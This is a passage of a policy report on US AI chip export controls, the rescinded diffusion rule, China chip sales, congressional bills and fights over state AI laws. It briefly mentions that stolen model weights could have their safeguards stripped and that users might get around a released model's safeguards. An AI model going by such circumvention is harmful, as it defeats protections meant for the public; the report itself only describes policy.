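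Officials wanted some of these exports to continue. They argued that American companies would need data centres abroad to serve foreign customers, and that foreign firms would find uses for AI that American ones would miss. Under the 2018 export control law, they also had to concentrate on technologies that could seriously threaten national security. They therefore required a licence for every destination, with a series of exceptions.

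### Controls on chips and on model weights

BIS measured computing power in Total Processing Performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI at the time, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. It runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

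The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, along with some slower chips with high computing power for their area. It measured each order by the total TPP of its chips, which let BIS set one limit for many different products.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of any closed (unpublished) model trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Officials expected models trained on that scale to make it much easier to develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Anyone who stole the weights could copy them, send them anywhere in the world instantly, and remove the model's safeguards.

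BIS exempted open models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have a reason to steal it. The export control would therefore cover fewer closed models as open ones improved. The AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department would decide which open model was the best. Foreign customers could still use even the most powerful American models over the internet.

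### The three groups of countries

The terms depended on where the chips were going and where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters. A Chinese company therefore could not get better terms by buying through a subsidiary in Germany.

- **The United States and 18 partners:** Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there without a licence. They had to certify once that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a controlled model.
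- **Embargoed countries:** Macau and 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists in full. BIS kept its existing strict controls on them.
- **The middle group:** every other country, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland. The new limits on chips applied mainly to this group.

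The groups also affected the rules for model weights. A company based in the United States or a partner country could store its model weights anywhere outside the embargoed countries if the data centre met security requirements. BIS would normally refuse a licence to companies based elsewhere.

### Two buyers in the middle group

Dividing each of the rule's limits by 15,832 gives its equivalent in H100 chips:

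| Limit | TPP | H100 chips, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 |
| Allocation for each middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
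| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

These results match the think tank's conversion, which TrendForce gives as 49,901 chips for a country and 1,699 for small orders. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* rounds the small-order figure up to 1,700, which would exceed the limit by one chip.

Suppose a Swiss university wants 1,500 H100s in 2026. Their combined TPP is about 23.7 million, which is under the annual limit, so the university needs no licence. It must buy directly from an exporter, not through a distributor, and certify that the order will not take it over the limit. Because the order is for more than about 200 H100s, the exporter must notify BIS before shipping. It must also send BIS the certificate within 30 days of shipping. The chips do not count against Switzerland's allocation. The university can buy another 199 that year, and its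 limit resets in January.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) treats the ultimate parent that owns the chips as the buyer, so a company could not get around the limit by ordering through several subsidiaries. But smugglers could have set up companies with different owners on paper, and BIS would have depended on buyers' certificates and its own investigations to catch them.

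A Swiss cloud company that wanted 20,000 H100s would need a licence and would have to apply with a firm purchase order. Its chips would use 40% of Switzerland's allocation. BIS would normally approve the application if enough of the allocation remained. If other Swiss buyers had already received licences for 35,000 H100s, only about 14,900 would be left, and BIS would refuse anything beyond that.

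The company would then have two ways to buy more chips. The Swiss government could give the United States assurances about protecting the chips, which could double the country's allocation. Or the company could apply to become an approved operator, whose chips would no longer count against the allocation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

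### The approved data-centre operators

BIS gave a national operator a separate limit in each country where it approved the operator. The limit covered all the chips the operator could have in that country at one time, not new chips each quarter. It grew eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, while the country allocation stayed fixed, so large buyers had a strong reason to accept BIS's security conditions. BIS set the limits about a year behind the size of cluster it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models.

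A universal operator had to be based in the United States or a partner country. One approval let it build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries, within limits on where it put its computing power:

- no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 partners;
- no more than 7% in any one country outside that group;
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States.

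For example, an American company with a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as Saudi Arabia.

### Objections and replies

Ned Finkle, who ran Nvidia's government affairs, complained on the day of publication that officials had drafted more than 200 pages of rules in secret. He also said the rules would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers. Some gaming chips were powerful enough to fall under the rule, but BIS let companies sell them without a licence outside the embargoed countries if the chips were not designed or marketed for data centres.

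The complaint about paperwork was stronger. BIS estimated that companies would have to make only 800 more filings, and that those under a licence exception would take an hour and a half on average. Even if every filing took that long, the total would be 1,200 hours. But that estimate covers only the forms. The conditions for approved operators would have been a greater burden, since they included vetting staff and suppliers and meeting a strict federal standard for cloud security. Universal operators would also have had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre. Most of this burden would have fallen on large cloud companies, because a small buyer needed only a certificate.

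Governments in the middle group had reason to feel insulted. The list of partners included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland, a NATO ally. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Every country in the middle group also had the same allocation, so India's was no larger than Iceland's.

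BIS replied that it had chosen countries that acted to prevent technology from being diverted, and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. But it did not publish its assessment of each country, so Poland could not see where it had fallen short. The limits were less harsh than the grouping suggested, because few middle-group countries were likely to want more than 50,000 H100s outside approved data centres. Officials were most concerned about the countries that did, such as the Gulf states.

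Before the rule appeared, Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, which rents out computing power, warned that it would hand much of the world market to Chinese competitors. He argued that customers who could not count on American chips would build around Chinese ones and then find it costly to switch back.

The best reply to the concern that the limits would push countries towards Chinese chips is that China had few to sell. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, whom Trump had put in charge of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to Chinese customers. American companies could also have kept selling abroad through approved operators. But this reply would weaken as Chinese production grew. A country planning a data centre for 2028 also could not know what its limit would be, because BIS had promised only to review the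 allocations every year.

According to TrendForce, the think tank also said that better hardware could in effect shrink the limits over time. The permitted number of chips would fall. AMD's newer MI325X performs 1,300 trillion operations per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. That gives it a TPP of 20,800 at 16 bits, just under the ceiling of 21,000 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later set when it opened a path for sales of such chips to China. A country's allocation would cover about 38,000 of them instead of 49,900 H100s. The total computing power would stay the same but be worth less as the leading developers built larger clusters. Officials intended this because they wanted the largest clusters to be in approved hands.

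The last objection was that the Biden administration had rushed the rule out before it left office. BIS did not ask for public comments beforehand, which the export control law allowed. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, nevertheless described the rule as "the product of a broad interagency process." Officials had worked on it for a year with the Defense, Energy and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. They also gave companies four months to comment before the companies had to comply, and BIS received 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

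Still, the published text shows signs of hurry. In their explanation, the drafters wrote in one passage that BIS would by default refuse every application to export controlled weights, and in another that it would by default approve applications for partner countries. They also wrote that BIS would count a country's chips by calendar year, but the binding text has it count them from the start of 2025. That difference could have tripled the allocation. With more time or an earlier round of comments, the drafters might have caught these mistakes.

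### Competition with China and dangers from AI

Most of the rule's limits on chips make sense only as a response to China and other rivals. Headquarters tests and worldwide licences would have made smuggling harder. The requirement that American companies keep half their computing power in the United States served American leadership but did not make AI itself safer, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous wherever it runs.

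The control on weights had two purposes. It would have made it harder for China to steal a leading model, but the drafters also feared that terrorists would use one to make chemical or biological weapons. That second danger comes from what the model can do, whoever owns it. The drafters cited evidence for it from the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security.

The drafters came closest to AI safety researchers' concerns in explaining why advanced AI should spread in stages. They wrote that a staged spread would allow "a fuller understanding of the risks posed by each generation of AI models" and give developers time to work on safeguards. They also quoted Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, which warned that AI could do harm even if nobody meant it to.

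But they did not mention extinction or a model escaping human control, and nothing in the rule would have slowed AI development in the United States. An American company could have trained a model of any size at home without a licence or a safety test, and could have published the weights, despite many safety researchers' objections to open models. Someone who mainly feared the technology itself would have had little reason to leave those gaps. Gibson Dunn told its clients in January 2025 that the concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials.

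## Why chip export controls were called "doomer" policy

Trump inherited two sets of rules on AI chip exports. Biden's officials had imposed controls on sales to China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. The diffusion rule of January 2025 covered the rest of the world. Trump's administration dropped the diffusion rule and kept the China controls, which it later loosened. Critics blamed doomers first for the diffusion rule and then for proposed new limits on sales to China, and some reports treat the two policies as one. The Washington Examiner, for example, described a Biden adviser's part in restricting sales to China, then wrote that the Trump administration had rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports", although it had rescinded only the diffusion rule.

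### The rescission of May 2025

Nvidia opposed the diffusion rule from the day it appeared but did not mention doomers at first. In its January 2025 statement, Nvidia praised Trump's first administration for letting American companies "compete and win on merit". The National (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in February with Howard Lutnick present. Officials from the United Arab Emirates discussed chip exports at the White House in March.

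BIS announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) says the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia and European officials had made much the same complaints in January. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce the rule and called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The announcement does not mention doomers, effective altruism or human extinction.

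BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, which the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) summarises:

- Chinese companies had probably developed or made their advanced AI chips, including three of Huawei's Ascend models, in breach of American controls. Anyone using those chips might therefore be breaking the law too.
- Exporters might need a licence if they knew that a customer would use their chips to train AI for Chinese companies, and that the AI would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.
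- Sellers should watch for signs of smuggling and check new customers more carefully.

All three documents dealt mainly with China. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that BIS seemed to have accepted criticism that worldwide limits were too broad. Officials who dismissed fears of advanced AI could still want to keep chips from a rival's military.

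BIS promised to publish a regulation formally repealing the diffusion rule and a new rule to replace it. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that BIS gave no date for the replacement and did not describe it. By the end of 2025 BIS had published neither, and there is no clear sign that it has done so since. The diffusion rule therefore stayed in the regulations, unenforced.

On the day of the announcement, David Sacks was in Riyadh at the start of Trump's tour of the Gulf. He complained that the diffusion rule had "literally restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology all over the world", Reuters reported. During the tour, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus that would reportedly need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. The rule would have required most of those chips to go to approved operators that met American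 security conditions.

The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) described the rule as an attempt to balance control of the technology, sales of American products and leverage in deals with individual countries. Trump put more weight on sales and deals. The Gulf negotiations and the compliance deadline are enough to explain when he acted.

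### From "tall tales" to "doomer science fiction"

Anthropic wanted BIS to keep the diffusion rule and tighten it. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* lists the company's requests from the spring of 2025, which included lowering the number of chips that middle-group countries could buy without a licence and giving enforcement agencies more money. To show that smuggling was a serious problem, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed them with live lobsters. On 1 May, according to Fortune, an Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales".

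Both stories came from real customs cases, according to TechSpot. In 2023 Hong Kong officers arrested two people for smuggling 70 "computer display cards" with 617 pounds of lobsters. Officers also caught a woman entering China with 202 Intel processors under a false belly. But the Intel processors were not AI chips, and "display cards" could mean ordinary graphics cards, so neither case shows that smugglers had moved chips under US export controls.

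Nvidia had criticized Anthropic's weakest evidence of chip smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department said one smuggling network had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

Anthropic also appealed to the president's record, writing that his first administration had "correctly diagnosed" AI's importance in competition with China (quoted in PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning 'Tall Tales' About Chip Restrictions*).

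Sacks connected the diffusion rule to effective altruism at the end of May on All-In, the podcast he co-hosts. The unedited transcript of the episode, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, identifies speakers only by number, but the speaker is almost certainly Sacks. He said effective altruists had "a very specific ideological and political agenda" of global AI governance, which he said meant regulating computing power, passing safety rules, signing international agreements and building social policy into AI. He said Biden's actions matched this agenda. Among his examples was the diffusion rule, which he described as "extreme restrictions on proliferation of servers of computing power". He added that powerful Biden officials now worked at Anthropic.

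Sacks was right that many people who worry about AI risk favour controls on computing power, because chips are easier to count than software. But that doesn't show that their proposals led to the diffusion rule, which resembled them only in part. Under the rule, the United States alone would have decided who could buy chips, and American companies would have had to keep at least half of their computing power at home, an unlikely design for people trying to place AI under an authority above nations.

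When Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan discussed chips, he argued mainly about America's share of the world market.

Huang began with a business argument too. In May 2025 he said, "Export control was a failure" (Dyos, 2025, *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*). His evidence was that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% in four years. That shows the controls hurt Nvidia's business, but not that they failed, because officials had imposed them to reduce the number of advanced American chips in China.

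Nvidia began using the doomer label that September, when the Senate was considering a bill to give American buyers priority over Chinese ones. In a statement in Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025), the company called the diffusion rule "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction". In the fuller text in Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?*, it accused "pundits feeding fake news to Congress" of trying to overturn Trump's AI Action Plan. Yet the White House had written in that plan that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security.

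According to The New York Times (2025), Nvidia shocked the bill's Republican supporters by lobbying against it as left-wing paranoia. The "doomer" label was useful to Nvidia in a Republican Congress. A senator who voted to allow chip sales to China might look soft on China, but not if the alternative was seen as a doomer policy left over from Biden.

Huang himself used the word "doomers" in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). Asked what he had learned about Washington, he said he was surprised by "how deep the doomers were integrated". He thought their "science fiction" frightened policymakers who did not understand technology, and that spreading it sometimes helped companies raise money or "secure regulatory capture". But he then discussed Americans' falling enthusiasm for AI and the danger of adopting it too slowly at home, and did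 not name an export rule that doomers had written.

### Where the China controls came from

Trump's first administration began the policy of keeping advanced chips from China because its officials feared espionage and Chinese military power, not AI that might escape human control. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the telecommunications company Huawei on the Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. Huawei could still have its chips made in Taiwan, so in 2020 the department required foreign factories to get a licence before using American technology to make them. That December it added SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to the list, citing its ties to the Chinese military. The administration also pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China.

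In October 2022 the Biden administration extended this approach from named companies to the whole country. BIS said that China could use advanced chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. The limits covered powerful chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips, which is necessary when thousands of them train a model together. Nvidia then made versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS restricted those versions too by setting limits on computing power alone, so Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay below the new limits.

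Effective altruists' influence is easiest to find in the 2022 rules. Jason Matheny had founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that depended on Open Philanthropy's money. Its researchers had argued since 2019 that the United States and its allies should jointly restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The Washington Examiner reports that Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Semafor later called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the limits on chip exports. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy counted chip controls as a success.

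Donors who feared AI therefore helped pay for some of the expertise behind the controls, but this doesn't show that they captured the policy. Matheny left the White House four months before BIS issued the rules. Buchanan told the paper that he had spent his whole career trying to ensure that "the United States — not China — leads the world in AI". He worked for Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, who had become known as a foreign policy aide to Hillary Clinton. Sullivan told the journalist Tina Nguyen that the chip controls were "one of the most important moves that we made".

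Someone who fears that AI will escape human control may also want fewer chips in China, because a rival that is far behind puts less pressure on American companies to cut corners. Buchanan or Matheny could have been motivated by both this fear and competition with China. But competition was reason enough for the people around them, and Trump's officials had already acted on it. Without CSET, the Biden administration would probably still have tightened the controls, though perhaps later and with less attention to the chips used for AI.

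The socialist magazine Jacobin drew the opposite conclusion from the same connections. Its article *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused effective altruist think tanks of using their access to Biden's White House to push "a hawkish anti-China agenda". That accusation fits the 2022 controls better than Sacks's talk of global governance does, because officials meant the controls to widen the American lead.

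### The H20, the H200 and a restricted model

Trump tightened the China controls before he loosened them. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which in practice stopped the sales. This ban came a month before the repeal of Biden's diffusion rule and was unrelated to it, although Phenomenal World (2025) puts the ban after the repeal of Biden's rules. The H20 is not powerful by American standards, but its fast memory makes it valuable for running trained models.

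Huang lobbied Trump in person to lift the ban, arguing that the United States was better off if China depended on American chips. The administration reversed itself in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Hashim (2025) criticised the decision to loosen the controls in *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*. He quoted Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who had said that his company's problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips", not money.

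In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, in return for a 25% share for the government. The H200 has a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,832, the same as the H100. That is 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 (2,368), which his own administration had blocked eight months earlier.

Nvidia gained little business from Washington's permission to sell chips to China, because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. In the Stratechery interview in early 2026, Huang said he was not surprised, since China naturally wanted its own technology to develop, and he referred to the period since "we've left that market".

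In June 2026 BIS used its export powers on a model instead of a chip. Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, reports that Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline days after its release because BIS had sent the company a private letter restricting foreign access to it, apparently prompted by a concern that users could get round the model's safeguards. In this respect, officials who had mocked Biden for overreach went further than his diffusion rule, which had let foreign customers use even the most powerful American models over the internet.

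### The bills in Congress

Republicans in Congress wrote three bills to limit chip sales or track the chips after export.

| Bill | Introduced by | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, May 2025 | Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas | Require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location |
| GAIN AI Act, September 2025 | Senator Jim Banks of Indiana | Make chipmakers offer controlled chips to American buyers before selling them to China or other embargoed countries |
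| AI OVERWATCH Act, December 2025 | Representative Brian Mast of Florida | Let Congress review, and block, sales of advanced chips to adversaries, as it can with arms sales |

Nvidia objected that a tracking feature would give hackers a way into its chips. That is a reasonable engineering concern, though it depends on how the feature works. It is hard to call the idea doomer policy, since the White House's own AI Action Plan had recommended exploring location checks.

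Banks called his bill an "America First amendment". Its supporters, including Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation (quoted in Gizmodo), argued that chips were scarce, so every chip Nvidia sold abroad was one an American company could not use. Nvidia replied in a statement to Tom's Hardware (2025) that "we never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world". The company conceded in the same statement that the bill might have "good intentions", so it did not always treat supporters as doomers.

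Huang later made remarks that partly supported the case for the bill. When Stratechery asked him in 2026 whether power or chip production was holding the industry back, he said that supplies of nearly everything were close to their limit and that "you couldn't double anything, really". He also said that Nvidia had planned well enough to meet the demand it could foresee. But if supplies are that tight, serving a large new market would probably mean longer waits for some customers.

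In October 2025, the Senate passed a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) reported in November that administration officials were urging members to drop the measure. Congress left it out of the final law, which the hardware site 3DTested called a big lobbying win for Nvidia. The site also reported that supporters of the GAIN AI Act were preparing another bill, the Secure and Feasible Exports Act, to write the existing limits on chip sales to China into law.

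### The campaign against the AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast's bill attracted little notice until 15 January 2026, the day after Trump formally approved the H200 sales. About a dozen conservative accounts on X then attacked it within two days. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* compared their posts. Eight posts referred to winning or losing the "AI race", and seven claimed that the bill would "strip" Trump of power. Two posts spelled "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I, a mistake that people rarely make unless they are copying the same text.

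The bill had no Democratic sponsors, as the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation also reported, and Mast chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Several posters blamed Democrats, and one wrongly wrote that the bill had "a long list of degenerate Democrats" as sponsors. Laura Loomer, an activist with 1.8 million followers, called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and wrote that its supporters included former Biden staff and "Democrat AI executives" such as Dario Amodei.

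The repeated phrases are good evidence of coordination, but there is no proof that anyone paid for it. Model Republic found that several of the accounts seemed to have taken part in earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservatives to post, but said it did not know whether the firm was involved in this one. Nvidia had the most to gain from the bill's defeat, and Huang had publicly opposed it, but neither fact shows that the company organised the posts. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies, but it quotes the posts, so readers can compare them.

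Sacks reposted one of the attacks with the comment "Correct". Mast told Axios (2026), "My job is not to be a yes-man to David Sacks" or to Huang. A White House ally replied that Mast seemed to want to be "Huawei's Employee of the Month". The committee approved the bill overwhelmingly the following week. In September, Nvidia had accused supporters of chip limits of fearing AI too much, but these critics accused them of helping China win at AI.

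### Keeping China behind or keeping it dependent

Hawks such as Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, base their case on the fact that China cannot yet make enough good chips. At a House hearing on the H200 sales in January 2026, he complained that China already steals American intellectual property, "but we don't have to sell it to them". Smith (2026) also argues in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* that the controls are holding back Chinese AI, as Liang's remark suggests. In the hawks' view, each chip sold to China helps a rival train better models or run more of them, including for its army.

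Huang argues that controls push China to build a complete replacement for American technology. He says that half of the world's AI researchers come from China and that no country contributes more to open-source software. If Chinese developers write for Nvidia's chips, their open models will run best on American hardware when companies elsewhere adopt them, but if they write for Huawei's, the rest of the world may follow. Sacks makes a similar case in CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, warning that poorer countries could end up using Huawei's hardware and DeepSeek's models. He also says that Biden's rules were based on the assumption that China could not make enough chips to export. That is a serious objection to the diffusion rule, and it does not depend on what effective altruists believe.

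The two sides disagree about how fast Chinese production will grow. In its earlier analysis of the diffusion rule, CSIS judged that Huawei was at least one to two generations behind Nvidia and could not replace it in the short term. In the later paper, CSIS expected Chinese companies to compete with American ones around the world before long. Beijing's reluctance to buy Nvidia's chips is a problem for Huang's argument, because a government determined to be self-sufficient will not let its companies become dependent on them. The controls probably strengthened that determination, but China had been spending heavily on its own chip industry since 2014, long before any of them.

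Opponents of Mast's bill also say that the president needs chips to bargain with. The White House ally who mocked Mast told Axios that the bill would take foreign policy away from Trump. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues instead that a legal limit would help a president who wanted to refuse to sell chips, since he could tell Xi Jinping that the decision was not his.

Nvidia has far more money at stake in the China controls than anyone else in the argument. In the year to January 2025, it sold about $17 billion of products in China, 13% of its revenue. The New York Times reported that AI chip sales there could bring in as much as $50 billion over the following year, equal to 38% of Nvidia's total sales the year before. The H20 ban alone cost the company $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. Nvidia also has a long-term interest, because programmers who learn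 its software, CUDA, tend to keep buying its chips.

Some supporters of controls also have commercial interests. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would benefit from better chips, and Microsoft, which endorsed Mast's bill, needs the same chips for its data centres. Critics who accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that help it should apply the same test to Nvidia, which asked for weaker rules. Huang openly lobbied Trump to lift the H20 ban and succeeded within months. This comes close to meeting two of the three things that Carpenter and Moss require as proof of capture: a policy that moved towards a special interest, and deliberate, effective action by that interest. The third, a loss to the public, depends on who is right about China.

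## The fight over state AI laws

While Trump's officials were loosening limits on chip sales, they were also trying to stop the states from regulating AI. Preemption occurs when federal law or action overrides state law. Under the Constitution, Congress can pass a valid statute that overrides conflicting state laws or bars the states from regulating a subject altogether, but a president cannot do either on his own.

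Congress had passed no general law on AI, so the states wrote most of the binding rules. Because developers sell the same model everywhere, a strict law in one large state can set the terms for the whole country. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned of "a patchwork that could disrupt innovation" in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). People who wanted AI regulated objected that overriding state laws without a federal replacement would leave almost no rules specific to AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute recalled in Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) that the main objection to the first attempt to override state laws was that "you can't preempt something with nothing".

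### Who was behind the state bills

When David Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, his main complaint was about state regulation. In the same post, he held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. According to Axios' *New AI battle*, the White House had supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Anthropic called "too blunt", and the company endorsed a major AI bill in California after the moratorium failed.

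State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, a figure that opponents of state regulation often cited, but most of the bills died. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures adopted in 38 states that year. Only two laws from 2025, in California and New York, dealt mainly with catastrophic risks from frontier models, while 28 states had laws on deepfakes in elections. Broadband Breakfast lists algorithmic discrimination, workplace surveillance, data privacy and consumer protection among the other subjects of state AI legislation. Anthropic did not start this wave of legislation: Tennessee passed a law against AI imitations of singers' voices in March 2024, and Colorado passed one on algorithmic discrimination two months later.

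Sacks had a better case on the frontier laws. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a plan for reducing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 1047, it does not require a developer to hold back a dangerous model or be able to shut it down.

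Two of the bill's three sponsors had ties to effective altruist donors. One was the Secure AI Project, co-founded by Nick Beckstead, who had run the FTX Future Fund, a charity funded by Sam Bankman-Fried. The other was Encode, formerly Encode Justice, which has taken money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, according to The Stanford Review, a student newspaper that links both to Jaan Tallinn. The third sponsor, Economic Security California Action, came from outside the movement.

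But SB 53 also followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, had opposed SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only in September 2025, days before the final votes, so its endorsement may have helped the bill pass but does not explain where the bill came from.

Two Democrats, Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, wrote New York's RAISE Act. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul had it rewritten to follow California's SB 53 closely. Large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favour of the final version. Illinois lawmakers took up a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. That July, Anthropic said it had supported new transparency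 laws in several states, but that "transparency alone is insufficient" because models were advancing so fast (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026)).

Effective altruist donors and Anthropic therefore helped to pass a few laws on frontier models, but they had little to do with most of the patchwork of state laws that Sacks complained about.

### The ten-year moratorium

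The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025 as part of Trump's budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy or that treated it like other technology. The bill passed by one vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had.

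Senate budget rules required the moratorium to concern federal money, so Ted Cruz made it a condition of federal funding for broadband. He and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for state laws on child safety and people's voices and likenesses. She abandoned the deal a day later. The exceptions would have covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a court might have decided that Tennessee's law placed such a burden.

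Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he knew he had lost.

Anthropic and AI safety groups had opposed the moratorium, but so had 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general from both parties, and the music industry. The White House argued that 50 sets of rules would cause chaos and slow innovation.

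### The order of December 2025

Republican leaders in the House tried again in November, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported. They failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told federal agencies to do what they could without Congress:

- the attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court;
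- the Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states with such laws would lose some of their federal broadband money;
- the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Federal Communications Commission would look for ways to override state laws under their existing powers;
- two White House officials would draft a bill for Congress.

The draft bill was to leave in place state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. Sacks stressed that the administration would leave child safety laws alone (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Blackburn had defeated the moratorium over child safety.

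A draft of the order that leaked in November said that SB 53 rested on mere speculation about catastrophic risk, and it blamed state laws on people who were using fear to pursue regulatory capture. Trump signed a version without these passages. The signed order objected to 50 conflicting sets of rules and to states regulating beyond their borders. Its example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which it said might force AI models to give false answers.

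### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but in May, National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that the Commerce Department's list and both commissions' work had stalled. The four-page legislative framework that the White House published on 20 March had no legal force.

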